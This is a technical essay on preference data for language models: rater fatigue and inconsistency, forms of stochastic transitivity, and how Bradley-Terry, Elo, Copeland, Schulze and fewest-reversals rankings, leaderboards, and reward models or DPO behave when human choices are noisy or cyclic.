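The three answers about inflation discussed earlier rank A, B, C on accuracy and C, A, B on brevity. Suppose a rater starts the session by choosing the more accurate answer, so she picks A over B and B over C. By the time she compares A and C, she is tired of reading and picks C because it is shorter. Her choices form a cycle, even though none of them was random. If every session presents the pairs in that order and she always tires at the same point, the cycle will recur.

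Shuffling the pairs prevents this. If she chooses by accuracy 60% of the time and by brevity 40% of the time, then with shuffled pairs she always picks A over B, and she picks B over C and A over C 60% of the time. These choices satisfy WST but violate SST, which requires her to pick A over C every time. A rater needs to move between at least three rankings to have a cycle in her majority choices, because with only two, the more common ranking decides every majority.

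The pair a rater has just compared can also affect her next choice. Suppose she slightly favors whichever answer she hasn't just read, and a study keeps repeating the sequence A against B, B against C, C against A. From the second round on, the answer she hasn't just read is B in the first comparison, C in the second, and A in the third. She will lean toward B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle, even if she considers all three equally good. Shuffling the comparisons makes each answer the new one equally often, and putting comparisons from other prompts in between should weaken the effect further. Nobody seems to have measured this effect with AI answers.

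### Do raters get tired?

Broukhim and colleagues estimated from a fitted trend that people reading text took roughly 40% less time on the last of 20 comparisons than on the first. Their average scores didn't change, and the researchers interpret the speedup as growing efficiency rather than declining effort. That may be right, but the average would also stay the same if tired raters made more mistakes in both directions. The study didn't test whether raters became less consistent, and the 20 comparisons took under half an hour.

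The clearest decline over time appears in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

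Faster labeling doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels shrank from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that change came before agreement dropped. Tweet length doesn't explain the fall either, since agreement was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. However, even a long tweet is far shorter than most chatbot answers.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students were not paying full attention, because these students gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches. The evidence is thin. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and shuffling the final labels at random would give an average of about 1.6.

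Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. But the students spread the later batches over more days, with exams and deadlines in between, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from that of tiredness. Students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been working side by side. All these figures measure agreement between people, not each student's own consistency.

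*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 people in a photo-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their session to the second. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photos and then became much less accurate. The researchers were looking for such people in order to simulate them, so these cases show that such declines happen but don't show that they are common.

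Other researchers have assumed fatigue without measuring it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, told chatbots to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, a sensible precaution meant partly to reduce participants' fatigue. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that accounts for annotators' fatigue, but its annotators are simulated and programmed to become more fatigued after a set number of labels. Neither study shows how many AI answers a person can compare before her choices become less consistent.

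### Preferences made up on the spot

Even an alert rater may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common, drawing on decades of research in psychology and political science. In a 1964 survey study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway.

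Some people construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose one of two options but put a higher value on the other when they assessed each separately. People also respond differently to the same treatment depending on whether it is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

The effect on choice probabilities depends on whether a consideration comes to mind by chance or because of the pair being compared. If it comes to mind by chance, the rater behaves like someone who switches among several rankings, and can violate WST without ever having a circular preference. If the pair brings it to mind, her choices may be circular even within a few minutes, like those of the rater who always judged by the largest difference.

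The wording of the question could also make a rater inconsistent. She may choose one answer when asked which is more helpful and another when asked which she would rather receive. A study that changes the question partway through could therefore find cycles that neither question would produce alone. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to use this effect to bring people's choices closer to the model later used to interpret them. One experiment changed only the question, and another showed people extra calculations. Such a method could make choices more transitive, but it would also change the preferences that developers set out to measure.

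Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned about answers that have no preference behind them, or that depend on the wording or the order of presentation. But if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they accept that this is a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable.

### The same answer, scored 10, 50 and 100

To find out how common this is, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets of human ratings, both of which contain scores rather than comparisons. In PRISM, where people gave scores on a slider from 1 to 100, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart, which they counted as inconsistent.

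In more than half of those 136 pairs, though, the two answers differed. The researchers narrowed the pairs down to 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model all matched. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers then sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | No real preference | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
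| Constructed preference | 14 | A judgment made on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A real view that has not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that large contradictions occur but not how often. The categories are also interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but this was almost bound to happen, since they used that category when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content.

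It's also unclear whether these people changed their minds over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions. But at every turn of a PRISM conversation after the first, participants saw two answers from the same model, and several of the published examples are replies from the middle of a conversation. Some cases may therefore be identical answers that participants saw together. Different scores for those answers would still be odd, but they wouldn't be evidence that a preference changed from one day to the next.

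Kirk and colleagues did a similar check on their own data without selecting for inconsistency. They found 44 sets of identical answers scored by the same person (the matching number is a coincidence), usually because two related models gave the same reply to a prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. This suggests that people usually give identical answers nearly identical scores when they see them together, but it is little evidence of how they would score them a week later.

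Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM participants saw up to four different answers to each opening prompt, so many of these apparent inconsistencies may be different scores for different answers.

### Do inconsistent raters change the majority?

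The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests to an AI, not its answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. In 240 of these pairs (36%), the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

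That 36% includes four pairs whose prompts differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should often score them differently. The other three pairs are a better test, because the two prompts in each are meant to be equivalent. Ratings within these pairs differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the equivalence of these pairs is debatable. A single researcher decided it, and one of the pairs matches a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs with a question about where its chief executive went to college.

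Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these annotators, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that person's ratings at random, and classified people with a high ratio as inconsistent.

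They then simulated small panels by drawing five raters for each prompt, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the label flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to add both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, unless the researchers analysed fewer than 150 prompts. 11.3% is probably the better figure for the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

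The more consistent half also rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The paper describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering. But if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so a rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one will have varied ratings within that theme, while someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 will look very consistent. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, whose majority labels are easier to flip than those of ordinary prompts. The result shows that the choice of raters matters when panels are small, but not that the people filtered out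 lacked genuine preferences.

### Could it just be inattention?

A simpler explanation for the contradictory scores is that people weren't paying attention. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting look a lot like careless use of a slider. Several other published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the rater never moved the slider, if it started in the middle.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which they wouldn't expect from pure carelessness. But attention comes and goes, so someone who passes a check may still be inattentive on other items. People may also pay less attention to some kinds of content, such as routine greetings.

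Having no preference and not paying attention have much the same effect on a rater's pairwise choices. In both cases she picks at random, which pulls her choice probability toward 1/2 and can't violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST). A preference she constructs during the comparison can reverse which output she tends to choose, so it can violate WST.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each person's items in ordinary annotation work hidden repeats, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would be enough to distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who agrees with herself 90% of the time, but not enough to measure ordinary raters very precisely. If a rater's true rate of agreement with herself is 70%, her result on 20 repeats could easily be anywhere between 50% and 90%.

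## Which ranking methods remain sound?

Every ranking method produces an order, even from choices that go in a circle. Whether that order means anything depends on which form of transitivity holds and, for some methods, on how often raters compared each pair. The arithmetic is the same for one rater's answers and for the models on a leaderboard, so this section calls both "items". Six methods are in common use or have useful guarantees:

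- Bradley-Terry finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.
- Elo, which comes from chess, updates the scores after every vote. The winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points and the loser gives up the same number. K is a constant, often 32.
- The average win rate, or Borda score, is an item's chance of beating an opponent picked at random.
- Copeland's method counts the opponents that an item beats more than half the time.
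- Schulze's method looks at chains of wins, such as A over B and B over C. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, and A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain back.
- The fewest-reversals method picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes.

The table shows what each method recovers with unlimited votes on every pair and no exact ties.

| Method | Bradley-Terry holds | Only SST holds | Only WST holds | Real cycles |
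|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | True order | True order if all pairs have equal counts | Can be wrong | Depends on the counts |
| Elo | Roughly the true order | As Bradley-Terry | Can be wrong | Also depends on which votes came last |
| Average win rate | True order | True order | Can be wrong | Average strength against these opponents |
| Copeland | True order | True order | True order | Condorcet winner first, if there is one |
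| Schulze | True order | True order | True order | Condorcet winner first, then overrules weak wins |
| Fewest reversals | True order | True order | True order | Condorcet winner first, then overrules the wins with the fewest votes behind them |

The entries for average win rate apply when every opponent counts equally. In that case, as *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* notes, sorting by average win rate gives the true order under strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

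Bradley-Terry ranks items in the same order as their average win rates when every pair is compared equally often. Its best-fitting scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and when pairs are compared equally often, a higher score always means more expected wins. So Bradley-Terry can get the order right even if its probabilities are wrong.

Bradley-Terry can rank answers incorrectly under strong stochastic transitivity (SST) if some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose a rater's true order of four answers, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and she picks the better answer 80% of the time in every pair. She compares A with D, C with D, and B with C many times, and never compares the other pairs. Bradley-Terry gives A and C the same score, because each beats D 80% of the time. It ranks B above both because B beats C, and predicts that B would beat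 A 80% of the time, when in fact A would beat B 80% of the time.

### When the best answer has a mediocre average

Under weak stochastic transitivity (WST) alone, equal counts no longer help. Suppose answers B and C are nearly identical, but C has an obvious mistake, and A takes a different approach. The rater picks B over C 95% of the time. She finds A hard to compare with either, but picks it over each of them 55% of the time.

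| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% | 0 |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average because it beats C by a wide margin. Bradley-Terry also ranks B first, and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time. Copeland, Schulze and fewest reversals all give the order A, B, C.

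These choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) as well as WST, so even MST doesn't guarantee that ranking by an average is sound. However, the example only works with a very lopsided pair. The extra decisiveness measured between related models on Arena is far smaller, and correcting for it hardly changes the leaderboard.

### How many comparisons does each condition save?

Stronger forms of transitivity let us infer more from each comparison. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) works out how much more for methods that choose each new pair based on earlier results and aim to be approximately right with high probability.

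| What holds | Task | Comparisons needed for n items |
|---|---|---|
| WST | Find the best item | At least proportional to n² |
| MST | Find the best item | Proportional to n |
| SST and the stochastic triangle inequality | Rank all items | Proportional to n log n |

Doubling the number of items at least quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find the best one in the worst case under weak stochastic transitivity (WST), but only doubles it under moderate stochastic transitivity (MST). WST allows nearly every pair to be almost even. Each item except the best might have just one opponent that clearly beats it, and finding that opponent can mean trying nearly every pair. MST rules this out, because if A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, then A must clearly beat C.

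Under the stochastic triangle inequality, A's lead over C can be no larger than A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, where a lead is the win rate above 50%. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A can beat C at most 80% of the time. This condition is stricter than the triangle inequality for the random preference model, and the Bradley-Terry model satisfies it. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) presents a ranking method for this case that uses a number of comparisons within a factor of (log log n)³ of the theoretical minimum.

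Predicting choice probabilities is harder than ranking. Shah and colleagues studied how accurately all the probabilities can be estimated from one comparison of each pair of n outputs. Under Bradley-Terry, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under SST it shrinks almost as fast, at worst in proportion to (log n)²/n, though they suspect that no fast algorithm can compute their best estimate. Under MST or WST, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. So if a rater satisfies only WST, we may be able to recover her order but not predict from her other choices how often she would pick A over C.

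For some choices that satisfy SST, the error of any one-score model stays above a fixed level no matter how many items there are. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, Thurstone's model had this persistent error when the better item won 90% of the time in every pair.

### What does it cost to assume only WST?

In *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, Zhang and Chen (2025) tested a version of the fewest-reversals method and proved that, under WST, the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order falls to zero as the number of items grows. This holds even if raters leave many pairs uncompared, provided no kind of pair is much rarer than the rest.

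They also simulated 100 items with an average of two comparisons per pair. In the first row of the table, the better item's chance of winning was a random number between 50% and 100%. In the second, it was 75% to 85% for items in the same half of the ranking and 65% to 75% for items in different halves, which breaks SST more severely.

| True choice probabilities | Bradley-Terry | Counting wins | Fewest reversals |
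|---|---|---|---|
| WST, random | 6.8% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| WST, distant pairs closer to even | 8.4% | 10.3% | 1.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The figures are the shares of pairs put in the wrong order. The fewest-reversals method misordered far fewer pairs than Bradley-Terry when strong stochastic transitivity (SST) failed, but about 70% more when the Bradley-Terry model was true. Its advantage under weak stochastic transitivity (WST) was even larger with 500 items.

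These simulations make the fewest-reversals method look better than it would be at ranking AI outputs. Neighbours in the simulated rankings were usually easy to tell apart, with the better one winning about 75% or 80% of the time on average. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often almost even, so a few votes on a pair are weak evidence of which is better. Bradley-Terry can also use votes comparing each with other opponents to separate them, but the fewest-reversals method uses those votes much less efficiently. Shah and colleagues likewise found that an estimate based on the fewest-reversals order works well if no pair is close to even, but not under SST in general.

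Finding the order is also computationally hard, because 100 items have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. Zhang and Chen start from an approximate solution and rearrange three neighbouring items at a time until no rearrangement improves it. In more than 95% of their simulations, this method found an order that fitted the votes at least as well as the true order.

### How the number of votes can decide a cycle

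Suppose the choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If raters compare every pair equally often, each item wins half its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three equal scores.

But suppose there are 1,000 votes on A against B, 1,000 on B against C, and only 100 on A against C. A wins 600 votes against B and 40 against C, for a total of 640. Let d be the gap between the scores of A and B, which by symmetry is also the gap between B and C. The best-fitting scores have to give A the right number of wins:

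1,000 × F(d) + 100 × F(2d) = 640

where F is the Bradley-Terry curve. The solution is d = 0.30. The ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, although A actually loses 60% of those votes.

This order came from how often each pair was compared, not from anything about the items. If A and B had been compared least often, the same rater would have appeared to rank the items B, C, A. The Bradley-Terry ranking contradicts whichever result has the fewest votes, and collecting a thousand times as many votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the order.

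Other methods can make the same mistake:

| Method | Equal counts | 1,000, 1,000 and 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Tie | A, B, C |
| Wins divided by all votes | Tie | A, B, C |
| Average of the two win rates | Tie | Tie |
| Copeland | Tie | Tie |
| Schulze, with wins measured as percentages | Tie | Tie |
| Schulze, with wins measured in votes | Tie | A, B, C |
| Fewest reversals, counting votes | Tie | A, B, C |

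Giving each pair the same total weight removes the problem for all of them. But a pair with 100 votes then counts as much as a pair with 1,000, even though its result is much noisier.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on which opponents are included. Suppose a lab adds a near-copy of C that has the same results as C against A and B, and is even with C. B now beats two opponents 60% of the time and loses to the third 60% of the time, so its average rises to 53%, while C stays at 50% and A falls to 47%. B ranks first only because C was duplicated. Copeland's method has the same weakness. Schulze's method is designed to resist copies, and leaves all the items tied here.

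Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, point out that a global ranking isn't well defined if transitivity fails, though an item's average strength within a chosen group still is. Their model estimates choice probabilities without assuming any order. When they fitted it to professional matches in the video game *StarCraft II*, more than 70% of triples in the best version violated a condition equivalent to SST. That version predicted matches better than Bradley-Terry did, but similar models predicted Arena votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry.

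### Four methods on human votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking methods on two sets of human votes. The Arena set has 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The SLAM set has 2,858 votes on 11 models, which appeared about equally often.

Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, the methods tested were Glicko (a version of Elo that tracks how uncertain each score is) and a Markov chain. The chain simulates fans who each support one model. Each fan repeatedly picks a random match that their current model played and usually supports the winner next. The model with the most fans ranks first.

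| Method | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A ranking method keeps a triple in order if A wins most votes against B, B wins most against C, and the method ranks them A, B, C. The prediction score, which has a maximum of 1, compares predicted wins with actual wins in votes the researchers held back.

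Bradley-Terry did best on the first measure, but a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a ranking is wrong. SLAM has only about 52 votes per pair, so a model that wins 55% of the time in the long run would lose the majority vote in about a fifth of such samples. A good ranking should still place that model above its opponent. The study also found no significant inconsistency in either dataset, so these percentages can't show how well the methods handle real cycles.

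Bradley-Terry's low prediction score on Arena is puzzling. Daynauth and colleagues say it overrates strong models when votes are uneven, citing GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each model's total wins in the data used to fit them, so they shouldn't greatly overrate a model with that many votes. The treatment of ties may explain the low score. If the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry without ties and then used it to predict wins out of all votes, including ties, it would predict too many wins.

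Their case against Elo is stronger. Elo's results changed a great deal with K, and its ranking didn't become stable even after they averaged over more than 1,000 random orderings of the votes. The scores never settle, because each new vote moves them as much as the early ones did. By a rough calculation, if two equally good models faced only each other with K set to 32, their scores would typically be about 75 points apart, enough to predict a 61% win rate for the higher-scoring model. With K set to 3, the typical gap would be 23 points.

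Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. Glicko provides uncertainty estimates, which are useful for new models with few votes, but Bradley-Terry can provide them too.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Some benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single baseline. If SST holds and A ranks above B, A beats every other model at least as often as B does, so with enough data B won't score higher than A against any baseline. If only WST holds, the choice of baseline can reverse their order. In the earlier example, A wins 55% of its comparisons with C and B wins 95%, so using C as the baseline would make B look much better than A.

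Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of baseline model changes rankings on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so their results describe a language model's choices rather than a person's. They ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and two baselines agreed on the exact rank of 61% of models on average.

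Exact rank is a strict measure, since one model that jumps five places also shifts five others. Some of the changes must also be noise, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about three points. The models' overall win rates also contained no cycles. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat Claude 68% of the time. The two GPT models are therefore level if GPT-4o is the baseline and four points apart if Claude is. These figures would even satisfy SST if GPT-4 Turbo were slightly better than GPT-4o and its win rate had been rounded to 50%.

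Xu and colleagues then had the judge compare every pair of models, and ranked the models with Bradley-Terry. They checked the result against Arena's ranking.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Rank correlation (Kendall) | Pairs out of 190 in the opposite order to Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Every pair | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
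| Every pair, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrected the order of about 17 of the 190 pairs of models, while comparing every pair corrected only four or five. Comparing every pair also takes ten times as many judgments, so part of its gain may come from more data rather than from avoiding a bad baseline. A design that needs fewer judgments, matching each new model with about five opponents close to its estimated level instead of all 19, performed almost as well.

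### Does the choice of method matter when cycles are rare?

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* compared five ranking methods on votes by four language models, which judged the coherence of summaries from eight systems. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were circular, depending on the judge. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of systems each ranking put in the same order as human scores did. These counts were calculated from the published correlations.

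| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 22 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Bradley-Terry | 22 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Copeland | 22 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Schulze | 23 | 23 | 15 | 23 |
| Fewest reversals | 23 | 23 | 15 | 23 |

With so few cycles, the choice of ranking method hardly mattered. No two methods differ by more than one pair, while the best and worst judges differ by nine. The study doesn't show how the methods would compare on human votes, and eight systems are too few to detect a small advantage of one method over another.

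### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be fragile even if every rater's comparisons are transitive. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model in a Bradley-Terry ranking (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
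| Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Arena, removing two human votes moved one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Surprising results like these affect Bradley-Terry scores the most, because a vote's effect is proportional to the gap between the result and the prediction. Losing a match that a model had a 95% chance of winning lowers its score almost twice as much as losing an even one.

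If removing two votes swaps two models, that mostly shows that they were almost tied and that the data were not enough to establish which was better. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes and wins 75% of them. Removing two losses that each had a 5% chance of happening would raise its score by about 2 Elo points, while the margin of error on that score is about 25 points either way. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings were more fragile where scores were closer. MT-Bench's rankings may be stable partly because it has only six models, though Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions helped.

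Intransitivity makes a ranking fragile in a different way, which a test that removes votes can miss. In the cycle with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 votes, it would take the removal of about 160 of the 2,100 votes, or nearly 8%, to move A out of first place. By this test the ranking is more robust than any in the table, but A is first only because raters seldom compared it with C.

A better check for intransitivity is to refit the Bradley-Terry model with every pair weighted equally. If Bradley-Terry holds, the scores should change only within random error. In the cycle, equal weighting removes A's lead. More votes can resolve a near-tie by shrinking the margin of error, but they can't fix a ranking that depends on how often each pair is compared.

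### Which method suits which problem?

If a rater's inconsistency is only noise around a single score per item, Bradley-Terry is the best choice. It handles uneven counts and missing pairs, and it uses a small number of votes efficiently. Items whose scores are within the margin of error should share a rank. Elo has no advantage here unless scores have to be updated after every vote.

If SST fails but WST holds, the best ranking method depends on the number of votes per pair. With hundreds of votes on every pair, Copeland or fewest reversals will find the right order where Bradley-Terry might not. With only a few, majorities are unreliable, and the errors this causes in Copeland and fewest reversals may well outweigh their advantage. Bradley-Terry with equal weight on every pair is then a sensible compromise, especially if the SST violations are as small as those on Arena. Direct votes between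 A and B are a better measure of how often A beats B than the scores are, because the scores can be wrong about a single pair even when the order is right.

When comparisons contain true cycles, a useful first step is to look for a Condorcet winner, an item that beats all the others. Copeland, Schulze and fewest reversals always rank such an item first, but Bradley-Terry and the average win rate may not. If there is no Condorcet winner, the most accurate report is that the items in the cycle are tied. If a developer must have a single order, Schulze's method, with wins measured as percentages, is a reasonable way to break the cycle, provided the wins differ in strength by more than random error would explain. The average win rate measures only how an item does against a given set of opponents, and it remains meaningful as long as the report names that set.

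Nobody knows in advance which of these cases applies to a given rater. Running both Bradley-Terry and Copeland on the same votes takes very little compute, and the pairs they rank in opposite orders are the ones worth asking the rater about again.

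## Which reward models remain sound?

A leaderboard needs one score per chatbot, but a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, including answers no person has judged. Mistakes in these scores can change how a chatbot trained on them behaves.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A scalar reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. We can write this number as r(x,y), the reward for response y to prompt x. For each comparison in the training data, the loss is

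loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is near zero if the winner already scores much higher than the loser, and large if it scores much lower. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and a surprising choice moves them further.

If a rater picks A over B with probability p and the scores predict a probability of q, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. So with enough comparisons, the predictions match the rater's choice probabilities, provided some set of scores can match them all.

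Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Developers normally train a chatbot to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best chatbot under this rule gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. DPO uses this formula in reverse. If the chatbot's current probability is π, the reward it implies is β log(π/π₀), plus a constant that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Putting this implied reward into the loss above trains the chatbot directly on people's choices. Each answer still has a single number attached to it, so, as Xing notes, DPO makes the same assumption about choices as an ordinary reward model.

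### Cycles that come from noise

The Bradley-Terry rater from earlier picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 77.8% of the time. If she goes through the three pairs 1,000 times, about 187 of those passes will produce cycles. The cycles do no lasting harm, because the loss is a sum over single comparisons and so depends only on the total wins in each pair. A beats B about 700 times, B beats C about 600 times and A beats C about 778 times, and one set of scores fits all three totals.

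A developer who deleted the cycles as mistakes would make the data worse, because every preference would look stronger than it is. In the remaining 813 passes, A beats B 74.6% of the time, B beats C 62.3% and A beats C 84.2%.

Real training sets rarely repeat a pair, so the averaging happens across similar prompts and answers. Averaging only reduces errors that differ from one comparison to the next. If raters consistently favor a familiar format, the reward model will favor it too. Xing points out that single scores can represent this bias perfectly, so a test for cycles wouldn't detect it.

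Noise also increases the number of comparisons needed for training. Xing shows that if raters distinguish answers half as sharply, learning which of two answers is better takes about four times as many comparisons.

### What does a real cycle cost?

In the cycle from the last section, a rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives all three answers the same score, so a scalar reward can do no better than predict 50% for every pair.

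The loss per comparison is then log 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

so the scalar reward loses about 0.020 nats per comparison. The table shows how the cost grows with the strength of the cycle. Its last column is for a ranking that matches two of the three links, which is the most any ranking can do.

| Each link in the cycle | Extra loss, in nats | Accuracy if the cycle is known | Best accuracy of any ranking |
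|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 55% | 51.7% |
| 60% | 0.020 | 60% | 53.3% |
| 70% | 0.082 | 70% | 56.7% |
| 90% | 0.368 | 90% | 63.3% |

A loss of 0.020 nats is small but measurable. With about 600 held-out comparisons, a test would have an 80% chance of showing that a model using the true probabilities predicts better. If only 5% of comparisons belonged to such cycles, the average loss would be 0.001 nats, and the test would need about 12,000 comparisons for the same chance.

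Equal scores are fairly harmless, because training on them doesn't push the chatbot toward any of the three answers. The danger comes from uneven data. If the rater seldom compares A with C, as in the example with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 votes, A gets the highest score for that reason alone. Training then pushes the chatbot toward A, even though the rater would pick C over A 60% of the time.

### What if only SST fails?

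A failure of strong stochastic transitivity (SST) mostly affects the predicted strength of preferences. Suppose a rater picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 65% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best scalar reward predicts 65%, 55% and 70%, respectively. It still ranks the outputs A, B, C, and the extra loss is about 0.005 nats, a quarter of the loss from the 60% cycle.

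Wrong margins still change the trained chatbot, because the reward appears in an exponent. With β at 0.5, the gap between A and C multiplies the odds of giving A instead of C by 5.3, whereas a gap that matched her choices between the two would multiply them by 3.4.

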